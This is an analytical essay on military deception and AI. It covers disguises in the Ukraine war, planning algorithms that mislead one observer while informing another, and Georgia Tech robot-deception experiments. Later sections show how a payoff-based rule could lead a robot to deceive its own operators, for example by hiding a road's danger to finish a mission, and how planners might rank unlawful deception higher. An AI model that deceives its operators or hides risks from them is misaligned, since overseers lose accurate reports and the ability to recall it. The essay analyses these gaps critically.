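Drones caused roughly 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties in the war in Ukraine by May 2025, according to *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which is based largely on a reporter's interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Soldiers on both sides therefore have strong reasons to look like something a drone pilot would spare. A Ukrainian pilot told the reporter that Russian troops had attacked his brigade's positions in Ukrainian uniforms. The article also describes Russian operations in civilian clothes and vehicles, and cites a retired Australian general who wrote that Russian scouts in towns often dress as civilians and are sometimes unarmed.

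If these accounts are accurate, they involve several rules. Attacking in the enemy's uniform breaches Article 39, though it is not normally perfidy. Scouting in civilian clothes does not itself kill anyone, but if the scout's reports are used to shell a position, a prosecutor might argue that the disguise caused the deaths. The defence would answer that it only let him get close enough to see. An assault from a civilian car comes closer to perfidy if the defenders held their fire because they thought the passengers were civilians.

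Using a civilian car is different from pretending to be a civilian. Ukrainian media have published pictures of Russian assaults in civilian vehicles fitted with anti-drone defences. Anyone who sees these defences is unlikely to believe that the vehicle is carrying civilians.

Human operators still authorised strikes when the article appeared, so any effect these disguises had was on the person watching the screen. One Ukrainian soldier said that AI guidance locks onto a target whether or not it is a civilian vehicle. A disguise would not help against such software, because it helps only if a person is trying to spare civilians or the software is designed to.

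The article reports that Ukraine has changed its drone training so that pilots treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats. White and colleagues' compliance paradox is the worry that armies will make their machines ignore protective signs after too many tricks, and something similar seems to have happened here with people. A single article is thin evidence, and the soldiers it quotes were also angry about other Russian violations, but the change is what one would expect if disguises had made pilots less willing to hold back.

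Russia has also sent wounded soldiers back into combat, some on crutches, and has reportedly used some to draw fire and reveal Ukrainian positions. This is hard to call perfidy, because the men are not feigning their wounds, and a wounded soldier who keeps fighting is not protected from attack. An enemy could easily exploit a classifier that spared everyone on crutches, but one that learned to ignore crutches would kill men who had stopped fighting.

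#### False orders and false surrenders

AI can also produce the deception itself. *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* considers a fake video of a surrendering unit, which could be perfidious if the unit used it to launch an attack. That seems right, and it matches the email example in the *Tallinn Manual*. The article also suggests that a fake video of a commander giving orders could be perfidious if it sent his troops into a trap. This is much less convincing, because soldiers who obey a false order are relying on their own chain of command, and the law of armed conflict does not guarantee that their orders are genuine. The U.S. Army lists false orders that appear to come from the enemy's commander among its legitimate ruses, and making the fake more realistic does not turn such a ruse into perfidy.

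Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones since 2023. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, though this is the brigade's own account of its success. In the drone surrenders, a pilot watched through a camera and guided the soldiers towards Ukrainian lines, so a human received the surrender.

A feigned surrender of this kind would deceive the pilot, so it could be perfidy even on Price's reading if somebody died as a result, but not if the man only smashed the robot. The soldiers in AI Frontiers describe many disguises but no feigned surrender to a machine.

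Soldiers may surrender to machines more often as machines replace infantry. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) describes a battle at Lyptsi, in Ukraine, in which an attacking force made up entirely of robots took a section of enemy trench. Defenders facing such a force can surrender by raising their hands to a camera, as long as somebody is watching the video feed. But the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov, cited by AI Frontiers, says that Russia has begun to use exploding drones that find and strike targets without an operator. Surrendering to one of these drones would depend on its software recognising the gesture.

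## Mathematical models of misleading one observer and informing another

Deception planners have to estimate what an enemy commander will think when a patrol reports a vehicle heading south. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, have developed models that let a machine calculate this estimate for its own route. In most of these models, the machine aims to mislead a single observer. In a few, it also aims to inform a second observer at the same time, which is roughly what a carrier must do to deceive the enemy without deceiving its brigade.

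### Inferring a destination from a route

Observers usually expect a vehicle to take a fairly short route. They can therefore judge each possible destination by how big a detour the vehicle would have made if it were going there. A common formula for this is:

P(goal | route) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−b × extra cost)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to the goal before the vehicle moved. The extra cost is the distance driven so far, plus the shortest distance left to the goal, minus the shortest distance from the start to the goal. The number b is higher if the observer expects efficient driving. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal and then scales the results to add up to 100%.

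Suppose both crossings lie 10 km from the carrier, which can drive straight across open ground. It is bound for the northern crossing but first drives 4 km towards the southern one, to a point 6 km from the southern crossing and 9 km from the northern one. A trip to the southern crossing would total 4 + 6 = 10 km, the same as the direct route. A trip to the northern crossing would total 4 + 9 = 13 km, which is 3 km longer than the direct route. With b = 1 and equal priors, the southern crossing gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 and the northern one gets exp(−3), about 0.05. The 3 km detour therefore lowers the probability the enemy gives the true goal to 0.05/1.05, or about 5%.

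The effect wears off once the carrier turns north:

| Position | Driven so far | Left to northern crossing | Left to southern crossing | Enemy's probability for north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 km | 10 km | 10 km | 50% |
| Turning point | 4 km | 9 km | 6 km | 5% |
| 2.6 km after the turn | 6.6 km | 6.4 km | 6.4 km | 50% |
| 5 km after the turn | 9 km | 4 km | 7.6 km | 97% |

The distance already driven adds equally to both extra costs, so it cancels out. The enemy's estimate therefore depends only on the carrier's starting point and current position. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) derives the same result for a more general model. Once the carrier is equally far from both crossings, the odds are even again, however convincing the feint was.

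Whether the feint works therefore depends on when the enemy commits himself. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) models an opponent who uses sequential hypothesis testing, adding up evidence until it favours one explanation strongly enough to act on. When the carrier turns, the evidence favours the southern crossing by about 20 to 1. A commander who acts at 10 to 1 has already sent his reserve south by then, while one who waits for 100 to 1 will see the carrier turn before he commits.

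The result also depends heavily on b. With b = 0.1, the same feint leaves the northern crossing at 43%, and even driving all the way to the southern crossing first would leave it at 26%. If the enemy thinks that the carrier wanders about, he learns little from its movements, so they can't mislead him much. Savas and colleagues point out that in the extreme case deception becomes impossible and their planner takes the shortest route.

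### Choosing a deceptive route

Savas and colleagues use this kind of observer model to choose routes. Their planner gives every location a score and looks for the route with the lowest total, on condition that the vehicle reaches its real goal with the highest possible probability. The score depends on the type of deception:

- *Exaggeration* makes a decoy goal look likelier than the real one. The score is 1, plus the observer's probability for the real goal, minus the probability for the likeliest decoy. The carrier's turning point scores about 0.1, whereas a point 4 km along the direct route north would score 1.9.
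- *Ambiguity* keeps all the goals about equally likely. The score adds up the differences between their probabilities, so it is zero wherever the observer cannot choose between them.

These correspond to what Bell and Whaley call showing the false and hiding the real. Ambiguity can require a shorter detour. If the carrier drives 4 km midway between the crossings and then heads north, its detour is just under 1 km, and the enemy still gives each crossing a 50% probability when the carrier turns.

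A planner that only minimised the score could leave the vehicle circling in a place where the observer is completely wrong, because staying there adds nothing to the score. Savas and colleagues therefore run a second calculation to pick the quickest of the equally deceptive routes.

In the first study with human observers, 320 online participants each saw part of a route through a small grid and guessed which of two goals it led to. The planner's routes produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route, and twice as often as an older method that improves a route through small local changes. A simple rule, visiting a decoy first and then the real goal, also produced more wrong guesses than the shortest route and the older method.

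The second study had 240 participants and four goals. The simple rule did much worse in this study because it picked the decoy nearest to the real goal, which in this layout just produced the shortest route. The older method did about as well as the new planner on participants' first guesses, but fell behind when participants could name two likely goals. The results are good for a formula, though each participant saw one drawing and had no reason to suspect a trick.

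Deception also takes time. In a simulation on Manhattan's streets with real traffic data, Savas and colleagues required the vehicle to arrive by a deadline with at least 80% probability. With 30 minutes, the planner chose a shortest route that deceived nobody, but with 40 minutes it sent the vehicle to the decoy first. A carrier that must arrive before dawn can use the southern feint only if it has time for the extra 3 km.

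### Adding the operator

If the brigade itself chose the northern crossing, its prior for that crossing is 100% and the feint cannot mislead it. Its prior for every other goal is zero, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. But if the carrier really did go south, a brigade that reasoned this way would keep explaining the movement as a feint.

The case is harder when the brigade has let the carrier choose the crossing. If the brigade and the carrier have a private link, the carrier can transmit its choice and then take any route. The operator's knowledge then depends on whether the message is true rather than on the route.

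Under radio silence, the brigade may have to watch the carrier through a drone camera, much as the enemy does. If both sides see the same movement, start with the same priors and expect the same efficiency, they calculate the same probabilities. After the southern feint, the brigade also gives the correct crossing a probability of 5%, and may send its engineers to the wrong one. Driving straight north would inform the enemy as well as the brigade, and no other route could inform one side more than the other.

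Researchers use "legibility" to mean acting so that an observer can infer one's goal, and "obfuscation" to mean acting so that an observer cannot. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning around human observers, says that a robot may have to deliberately make its behaviour less legible to its friends to hide its goal more effectively from its adversaries. It compares this to a footballer who feints to fool an opponent while signalling to a teammate.

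The footballer succeeds because the teammate knows something that the opponent doesn't. Better priors help in the same way, but only up to a point. Even if the brigade was 90% sure of the northern crossing beforehand, the feint reduces its estimate to 31%. The brigade would do better to know that the carrier always feints away from its real goal, because then driving south would reveal that it is going north. This works only until the enemy notices the habit.

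### Obfuscation and legibility in one plan

The best-developed method for exploiting such differences comes from Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati at Arizona State University, who began with one observer at a time. Their 2018 paper, *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, describes an observer who knows the possible goals and receives incomplete observations of what the machine does. The observer keeps a list of every situation that fits the observations so far and removes those that new observations rule out.

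A plan is k-ambiguous if it reaches the real goal and leaves at least k goals on the observer's list of possible goals at the end. It is j-legible if it reaches the real goal and leaves at most j. For example, suppose a robot is about to build either a chair or a table, and the observer can tell which type of part it is holding. Picking up a leg reveals nothing, because both have legs. To be legible, the robot should start with the seat or the back.

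Kulkarni and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so no method can be fast on every large case.

A second paper by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019), puts an enemy and an ally into the same problem. In its example, factories A and B each hold two packages, and a lorry has to deliver two of the four, so there are six possible pairs. Neither observer can tell individual packages apart, but the ally has a barcode database that shows which factory a package came from. If the lorry loads both packages from factory A, the ally knows exactly which pair it is carrying, while the enemy cannot rule out any of the six. If it loads one from each factory, the ally is left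 with four possible pairs.

The *goal difference* measures a plan's success. It is the number of goals left on the enemy's list minus the number left on the ally's, divided by the total number of goals minus one. The first plan achieves the best possible score, (6 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 1, and the second scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4.

Kulkarni and colleagues offer two ways to find such plans. An integer program, a type of optimisation with yes-or-no variables, finds the highest goal difference possible within a fixed number of steps. Alternatively, a search stops at the first plan it finds that leaves the enemy with at least k possible goals and the ally with at most j. If all goals are equally likely and both observers reason perfectly, the enemy can then identify the real goal with a probability of at most 1/k, and the ally with at least 1/j.

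The tests covered six standard types of planning problem, with 30 random problems of each type. On the three simpler types, the integer program achieved the highest goal difference, while the search was faster and found shorter plans. Only the search ran on the three more complex types, where it achieved average goal differences of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36. It hit the 20-minute time limit on 7 of those 90 problems.

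These problems had five goals each, so a goal difference of 0.25 means that the enemy's list was one goal longer than the ally's. If the enemy has three goals left and the ally has two, the enemy has a 33% chance of guessing correctly and the ally has a 50% chance. Kulkarni and colleagues show that this beats planning for either observer alone, but the advantage would be small for a brigade deciding where to send its engineers.

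The method also counts only the goals left on the enemy's list at the end. An enemy who sees the carrier arrive at the northern crossing has only that goal left, whatever route it took. The guarantee is therefore useful against an enemy whose sensors stay poor, such as one who can hear an engine but can't locate it. The approach of Savas and colleagues is a better fit against an enemy who has a clear view but must commit early.

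### When the planner is wrong about an observer

The 2019 method requires information about what each observer can sense and what each already knows. Kulkarni and colleagues say in a footnote that if the planner lacks the sensor models, or if both observers have the same one, the problem of balancing obfuscation and legibility does not arise. In their tests, they gave the planner the exact sensor models. In the complex problems, the enemy saw only the type of action, while the ally also got some information about the objects involved. They justify this difference by saying that a machine's owner would probably give an ally better tools.

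Neither condition is safe to assume in war. Suppose the brigade and the carrier agree before departure that one short halt means south and two mean north. The enemy can hear the engine stop and start but doesn't know the code. The carrier halts twice. In theory, this plan is perfect, because the enemy still considers two goals possible and the brigade only one, so the goal difference is 1.

If the enemy has captured the code, his list of possible goals also shrinks to one. He is then certain of the goal, although the plan was guaranteed to give him at most a 50% chance of identifying it. The actual goal difference is 0, but the planner still calculates it as 1.

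An error about what the ally sees can do more damage. If fog hides the second halt, the brigade counts only one, rules out the northern crossing and wrongly becomes certain that the carrier is going south. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that if only one goal remains on the ally's list, it is the true one, but the proof assumes that the ally receives exactly the observations the planner expects. Their model therefore allows for an observer who is unsure, but not for one who is wrong. A carrier that relied on the model would treat its brigade as fully informed and would have no reason to send a correction when radio silence ended.

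Savas and colleagues also assume that the planner knows how the observer reasons, including the efficiency he expects, and they leave the effect of errors in that knowledge to future work. The southern feint leaves the enemy's estimate at 5% when b = 1 but at 43% when b = 0.1, so a wrong guess about b could waste most of the detour.

### Enemies that block roads

An enemy who infers a vehicle's destination will usually act on that inference. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin model this in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025). The observer can place an obstacle at one of several points, and he chooses the placement he expects to delay the vehicle most, given his beliefs about its goal. The planner tries to give him beliefs that lead to a harmless choice.

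This changes the aim from giving the enemy a false belief to getting him to take an action that helps the deceiver. Military doctrine also judges a deception by the action it produces. Suppose the enemy can mine one approach, and the mines would add 5 km to any trip that uses it. When the carrier reaches its turning point, he expects mines in the south to add about 4.8 km to its trip and mines in the north to add about 0.2 km, so he mines the south. The carrier arrives after 13 km, whereas driving straight north into mines would have taken 15 km. If the mines added only 2 km, driving straight north into them would take 12 km, which is shorter than the route with the feint.

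Suttle and colleagues tested their planner on two small grid maps. Each map had what they call a critical deception window, a period in which both deception and obstacles made a large difference. It ran from step 1 to step 5 on the first map and from step 19 to step 30 on the second. If the obstacle came during the window, the new planner generally produced shorter trips than methods designed for passive observers, and it matched or beat a cautious planner that prepares for the worst obstacle. But an older ambiguity method did better in the last few steps of the second window. Outside the windows the results were mixed, and on the first map the older methods did better.

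On the second map, the older methods also wasted distance on detours towards decoy goals that the observer couldn't block. The carrier's planners would similarly need to know what the enemy can do about each crossing, and they could be wrong about that too.

### Enemies that learn

A brigade that supplies the same outpost every week gives the enemy many chances to study its feints. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, ran 100 simulations of 400 consecutive encounters each. The maps were grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares, with five possible goals. In each encounter, a small neural network predicted the goal from the first 40 to 60% of the route. It then received the full route and the correct goal, and adjusted itself.

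Fixed deceptive routes worked well at first because the network had trained only on honest ones, but they lost their effect as it learned. A planner that adjusted after each encounter also fell behind because it was always reacting to the previous version of the observer. Cao and colleagues' planner makes an additional adjustment every two encounters to account for the observer's learning. It kept the observer's probability for the true goal lowest throughout, though its routes were slightly longer.

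In a further test, pursuers headed for whichever goal the network rated most likely. They caught the vehicle more often as the network learned from more encounters, whichever planner the vehicle used, but the capture rate rose most slowly with the new planner. The new planner's advantage may be smaller in practice, because the simulation gave it the observer's full prediction after every encounter, while a real brigade would have to guess the prediction from where the enemy sent patrols.

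An enemy may also expect deception from the start. *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) models a pursuer that knows every beach where an evading vehicle could land and knows that the vehicle is hiding its choice. The pursuer acts while still uncertain and updates its estimate as the vehicle moves. Huang and Zhu find that this updating largely removes the benefit of planting a false belief at the outset. The pursuer can gain by deceiving in return if it is clumsy and pretends to be agile, but not if it is agile and pretends to be clumsy.

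A brigade under radio silence could learn its carriers' habits from past missions, since it eventually finds out where each carrier went. But the enemy often finds out too, and a planner that keeps changing the routes to stay ahead of the enemy makes them equally hard for the brigade to interpret. As the planner gets better at adapting, the brigade has more need of a separate channel.

### Teams of deceiving machines

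When there are several vehicles, the enemy may care more about how many are going to each place than about where any one of them is going. In *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (2022), a team hides its final distribution over several goals for as long as it can. For example, if ten carriers set out for two crossings, the enemy might know where the crossings are but not whether seven or three carriers will take the northern one. The deception is possible only while the enemy doesn't know the true split, because an enemy who knew it would respond to it however the carriers moved.

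A team can also hide which of its members is most important. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) considers an adversary who tries to infer this from the agents' behaviour. Without deception, the adversary correctly identifies the most important agent. Once the setting for the strength of deception reaches 50, that agent and its chosen decoys look about equally important, and the adversary attacks the most important agent less often.

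*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) presents the most flexible team planner in this section. The US Office of Naval Research partly funded the work. The planner looks only a few steps ahead, chooses at random among the possible moves while favoring those with lower penalties, and then plans again. In one simulation, two agents share 1,500 steps, of which they may use 450 for deception. If one agent has a lower penalty for moving, it makes the larger detours. In another simulation, four robots work in pairs, each pair carrying a rigid bar. One pair goes straight to its door, while the other heads for the same door before turning to its own.

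Fang and colleagues also simulate a volleyball attack in which three runners threaten the wrong side of the net and one keeps the real side open. The planner penalises departures from this 3–1 split but doesn't fix which runner takes which role, so an opponent can't rely on watching one runner.

Close coordination takes a lot of computation. If each robot has four possible moves and plans three steps ahead, it has 64 possible sequences, and four robots together have nearly 17 million. Fang and colleagues suggest ways to search only some of these. They also assume that every agent knows the real and false goals of all the others, so none has to infer them from movement. The observer is passive, and the model includes no operator who might be uninformed.

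### What the scores reward

All these models score what an observer believes or does, but none measures whether he holds back because the law protects somebody. Suppose the enemy's list could contain three goals: the northern crossing, the southern crossing and a field hospital. An ordinary feint leaves both crossings on his list and only the true one on the brigade's, for a goal difference of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If transmitting a medical code also put the hospital on his list, the goal difference would rise to 1. A planner that could transmit the code would therefore rank the unlawful plan higher.

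Designers can easily forbid a single action. Fang and colleagues give moves into obstacles an infinite cost, and the same would work for using the medical code. A resemblance, such as a route that looks like a medical evacuation, is harder to rule out, as with the network defence agent. A designer could include "protected vehicle" among the things the enemy might believe, and reject any plan that makes this belief much more likely. None of the planners described here includes such a check, which would again require an accurate model of the enemy.

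The two-observer method also assumes that the planner should inform its ally. The goal difference expresses this as a minus sign in front of the ally's count. If someone swapped the two observers, the same program would look for plans that reveal the goal to the enemy and hide it from the brigade. A brigade's engineers can check the formula to see which observer is which. If the carrier has instead learned its behaviour from a score that rewards arrival and penalises reported detours, that score may have no term for the brigade's knowledge.

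The brigade also needs to know much more than the destination, including whether the carrier met a patrol and which deceptions it was running. Kulkarni and colleagues' 2018 framework includes a version in which the observer already knows the goal and the machine clarifies its next actions, which comes closer to a proper report. But a false report of the carrier's route, option (f), could at worst leave such an observer unsure, because in the model the observer knows every way the carrier could have produced the report. A real brigade that takes the log at face value would believe the false route.

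## Robot experiments on deception

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology had small robots deceive each other in a laboratory several years before most of the planners described above appeared. Their work for the US Office of Naval Research made robot deception a separate field. Wagner and Arkin, in *Acting Deceptively* (2011), describe their study as arguably the first detailed examination of the subject.

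In an earlier experiment, in 2007, Floreano's research group evolved control programs for robots over many generations, keeping the ones that did best. Colonies of similar robots developed cooperative signals. When the group mixed the colonies and selected individuals instead of whole colonies, the robots came to signal that they were near food when they were not, although nobody had programmed them to deceive.

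Wagner and Arkin took a more deliberate approach. They wanted a robot that deceives only occasionally, so it needs some way to decide when.

### When to deceive

Their rule comes from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology that describes a situation by what each party gains or loses from every combination of actions. It uses two measures. *Interdependence* is how much each party's outcome depends on what the other does. *Correspondence* is how well their interests match, from 1 when they gain and lose together to −1 when one party's gain is the other's loss. The robot should deceive if

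interdependence > k1 and correspondence < k2.

If the other party's actions made no difference to the robot, fooling them would gain it nothing. If their interests matched, the truth would serve both. The thresholds depend on the application, and Wagner and Arkin used k1 = 0.49 and k2 = −0.33 for five standard situations:

| Situation | Interdependence | Correspondence | Deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
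| Cooperative: both do best by working together | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive: one party's gain is the other's loss | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust: cooperation is best unless one party suspects the other | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma: each gains by betraying a partner who cooperates | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken: a safe action with a middling outcome, or a risky one with an extreme outcome | 1.0 | 0.2 | Depends on the payoffs |

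In the cooperative example, each partner gets 12 points if both cooperate, 6 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Interdependence is 0.5, just above the threshold of 0.49, but correspondence is 1.0, far above the threshold of −0.33, so the robot should be honest. In the prisoner's dilemma, each partner gets 8 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that partner gets 0 and the other gets 12. Interdependence is 0.8, above its threshold, and correspondence is −0.8, below its threshold, so the robot should deceive.

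The choice of thresholds can change whether the rule calls for deception. Wagner and Arkin write that the cooperative situation fails both tests, but its interdependence of 0.5 narrowly passes the first. The competitive situation has the same interdependence, so if k1 were set to 0.51, a robot following the rule would not deceive in a purely competitive game. Chicken and trust also have identical values in the table, but only chicken counts as a borderline case.

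To test how useful the rule is, Wagner and Arkin filled 1,000 payoff tables with random numbers. Deception was warranted in 19.1% of them. A simulated robot that deceived in those cases gained significantly more than one that never deceived, even if the deception worked only 80% of the time. But the simulation assumed that the robot was able to deceive and did not penalize failed attempts. The 19.1% also depends on the thresholds and the random numbers, so it is not an estimate of how often a real robot would have reason to deceive.

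### Choosing a false signal

The rule does not tell the robot *how* to deceive. For that, Wagner and Arkin use the example of a robot at a military base that attackers are about to overrun. It hides in one of three corridors, and an enemy soldier will search only one. The robot proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses the left corridor. The soldier would gain 10 points by searching there and lose 10 by searching anywhere else.
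2. It works out what it would like the soldier to believe, by subtracting 20 points from the value of searching the left corridor and adding 20 to the others.
3. For each false signal it could produce, it predicts what the soldier would conclude.
4. It produces the signal whose predicted effect comes closest to the belief it wants, and then hides.

The third step requires a model of the mark. Wagner and Arkin use a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, to connect the robot's position with its heat, sound and tracks. If all three signs point to the right corridor, the model gives a 93.1% probability that the soldier will conclude the robot is there, and about 3.5% for each of the other corridors. Finding the robot on the right is worth 10 points, so searching there now seems to be worth about 9.3 points.

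Wagner and Arkin's main claim is that a robot deceives better the more it knows about its mark. Among other things, the robot needs to know what the mark can sense, since a false heat source is useless against someone without an infrared camera.

### Hide-and-seek

They tested the claim in simulated games of hide-and-seek. The seekers came in eight types, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision, including a type with no sensors. Before each game, the hider could ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors, and the seeker always answered honestly. The questions represented what a robot might learn by looking at its opponent, since a real enemy would not answer honestly. The hider escaped 78% of the time with no questions and 95% of the time with three.

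Most of this improvement follows from the set-up. A seeker without sensors must guess among three corridors, so it fails two times in three. Against the other seven types, a hider that knows the seeker's sensors can always choose a signal the seeker will detect. If every detected signal misleads the seeker, the hider's expected success rate is 7/8 + (1/8 × 2/3), or about 96%. A hider that picks a signal at random has a 50% chance of choosing one the seeker can detect, for an expected success rate of about 83%, slightly above the observed 78%. The simulation shows that the algorithm does what its designers intended, but not how easily it would deceive a real opponent.

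The seekers with no sensors were the hardest to fool. This contradicts "Jones' dilemma", the military maxim that deceiving someone gets harder as they gain more sources of information. This is probably because the simulated sensors picked up only the false signals. A real infrared camera might also detect the robot in the left corridor.

Wagner and Arkin then used two Rovio robots, small wheeled machines with webcams. Coloured markers stood along the paths to three hiding places, and a robot usually knocked over one or more of them as it drove past. Each robot first drove to every hiding place ten times to learn which markers tended to fall. To deceive the seeker, the hider drove towards one place, knocked over the markers there and then went to another.

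The deception succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a seeker that ignored the markers and guessed would fail two times in three, and would fail at least 15 times in about 30% of 20-trial series.

The false trail worked better than the hider's 15 wins in 20 trials suggest. The hider won all 13 trials in which it knocked over the markers it intended to. In the other seven, it knocked over the wrong markers or none at all, losing five and winning two by luck. If the seeker had been guessing, the chance of it failing 13 times in a row would have been about 1 in 200. However, the seeker's program always searched the place that the markers made most likely. The trials show that a robot can learn to lay a false trail and sometimes manage to do it, but they don't test whether the trail would fool a searcher who suspected a trick.

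### Squirrels and bluffing birds

The next project copied squirrels that visit empty food stores when a rival is watching. Shim and Arkin built a robot that patrols its full stores until it detects a competitor, then patrols empty ones (*Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior*, 2014). IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Learn Deceptive Behaviors from Squirrels* quotes Arkin suggesting that such robots could guard ammunition or supplies on a battlefield.

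In simulation, the competitor took an average of 7.69 minutes to find and raid a real store when the guard was honest and 10.4 minutes when it was deceptive. With 30 runs per condition, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment with physical robots was much smaller. Two blue baskets marked the real stores and three yellow cones marked the empty ones. The competitor wandered until it saw the guard stay in one place for more than three seconds, then drove there to look. Shim and Arkin ran five raids for each time limit from one to ten minutes. With a three-minute limit, all five raids succeeded without deception, but only two succeeded with it. With deception, all five succeeded only once the limit reached five minutes. Even if deception had no effect, a gap as large as the one at three minutes would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

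The deception delayed the raids but did not prevent them. A delay might be enough for a brigade waiting for reinforcements. The competitor was fairly easy to deceive, because it did not learn from empty stores or notice that the guard changed its route whenever the competitor approached. A human thief might realise that the places worth robbing were the ones the guard visited before it saw him.

The Georgia Tech group's other animal model is based on Arabian babblers, small desert birds that harass a predator in a group until it gives up. *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bioinspired Autonomous Robotic Agents* (Davis, 2012) describes a simulation of what happens when weak birds join in and pretend to be strong.

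According to Arkin, bluffing works best when the bluffers bring the group up to the minimum size needed to drive the predator away. Suppose that takes ten birds. Eight strong birds and two weak ones can drive it away, and no bird dies. With five strong birds and two weak ones, the predator attacks, and the weak ones are easy to catch. In these smaller groups, the fewest birds died when none bluffed, unless the simulation reduced the penalty for bluffing.

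This takes into account the harm a failed deception can do, which Wagner and Arkin's rule leaves out. When the carrier imitates a company on the radio, it is bluffing in much the same way. The bluff works if the enemy withdraws, but if he attacks, the carrier faces an assault meant for a hundred soldiers. Davis concludes that the results suggest such behaviour would be valuable in military situations, but a simulation of birds is weak evidence for that. Arkin wrote in 2012 that the group was still transferring the model to robots.

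### Human observers

In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, Ayub, Morales and Banerjee object that Wagner and Arkin's method cannot deceive people because people remember earlier encounters. Wagner and Arkin had limited their experiments to single encounters to keep the games from becoming a contest between learning algorithms.

The objection has some experimental support. Ayub and colleagues describe a study by Dragan and others in which a robot arm used three deceptive movements to hide which of two objects it was reaching for. It moved towards the wrong object first, switched back and forth between the two, or stayed midway for as long as possible. Each movement fooled people once but stopped working when they saw it again.

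Ayub and colleagues therefore made their simulated robot vary its tricks. They added versions in which it turned back at the last moment and also let it drive straight to its target. After each round, their program made the strategy it had just used less likely and the unused ones more likely. Thirty participants watched this robot for 20 rounds each, while another 30 watched one that chose its strategies at random.

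Participants moved a slider between 0 (the left target) and 1 (the right target) to show where they thought the robot was going. Their error was the average distance between the slider and the true target, so someone who left it in the middle throughout would score 0.5. The varying robot deceived people better than the random one, and kept doing so over repeated rounds. The participants were aged 18 to 25, watched a screen and had nothing at stake, so soldiers might respond differently.

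Once people expected deception, a robot could also mislead them by driving straight to its target, because the start of the direct route looked like the start of a feint. This could be a problem for operators, since a brigade that knows its carrier often moves deceptively may also misread it when it does not.

Other researchers have studied deception in games. Shim and Arkin summarise a Yale study in which a robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors, which made players more engaged and more inclined to attribute mental states to it. At Carnegie Mellon University, players enjoyed themselves more when a robot referee gave them false information about their scores. In a study by Terada and Ito, people felt deceived when a robot suddenly did something they had not predicted. These studies mostly concern how people react to deceptive behaviour, whereas a military deception normally fails if the enemy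 notices it.

*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) presents a robot that teases people while handing them a cone-shaped object, as Turkish ice cream sellers do. The robot always hands over the object in the end, which makes it clear that the deception is benign. The paper also notes that deceptive robots often lose their users' trust.

### Who and what the rule protects

Wagner and Arkin's method has two gaps that matter for a military robot.

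Like the route planners, it does not represent protected status. The rule for when to deceive depends only on payoffs, and the algorithm for choosing a signal depends only on the signal's likely effect. Suppose the hiding robot could also switch on a red cross sign over the left corridor, and its model predicted that the sign was more likely to keep soldiers from searching there than false tracks were to mislead them. The algorithm would then select the sign, although using it would be unlawful even if nobody came to harm.

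The rule also protects operators from deception only while the robot's model shows that their interests match its own. Suppose the carrier scores points only for completing its mission, and the brigade would call it back if told how dangerous the road was. The carrier's score then depends on the brigade's decision, and their interests conflict. If the values for dependence and conflict both cross their thresholds, the rule requires the carrier to deceive the brigade for the same reason it requires it to deceive the enemy.

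Wagner and Arkin observe that teammates rarely deceive each other because it would work against their shared goals. But this only describes how the payoffs usually turn out, and the rule contains no separate protection for teammates. The robot calculates both values from its own models of itself and its partner, so a mistake about what the brigade wants could lead it to deceive a teammate even when there is no real conflict between them.

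Some of the uses the researchers propose involve deceiving the people a robot is supposed to help. Wagner and Arkin mention a rescue robot that calms a panicking victim. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner add that a robot may need to deceive patients with Alzheimer's disease so that they receive proper treatment, and argue that deception may sometimes be necessary for a robot to act morally. There may be good reasons for this in a hospital, but a carrier that reasoned the same way could hide a danger from a nervous operator for the good of the mission.

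To rule this out, designers would need a prohibition on deceiving operators that applies whatever the payoffs are.

### The ethical governor

In the same paper, Arkin and colleagues describe a component called the ethical governor that could enforce such a prohibition, although they did not connect it to their work on deception. It is a filter between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine running within safe limits.

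The governor screens only lethal actions. When the robot proposes to fire, the process is roughly this:

1. The governor turns sensor and mission data into simple statements, for example that the target is inside a permitted zone or close to a medical facility.
2. It compares the statements with prohibitions based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the shot.
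3. It checks whether the rules of engagement require the shot, and blocks it if they do not.
4. It looks for the combination of weapon, aiming pattern and firing position that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If no option is proportionate, the robot does not fire.

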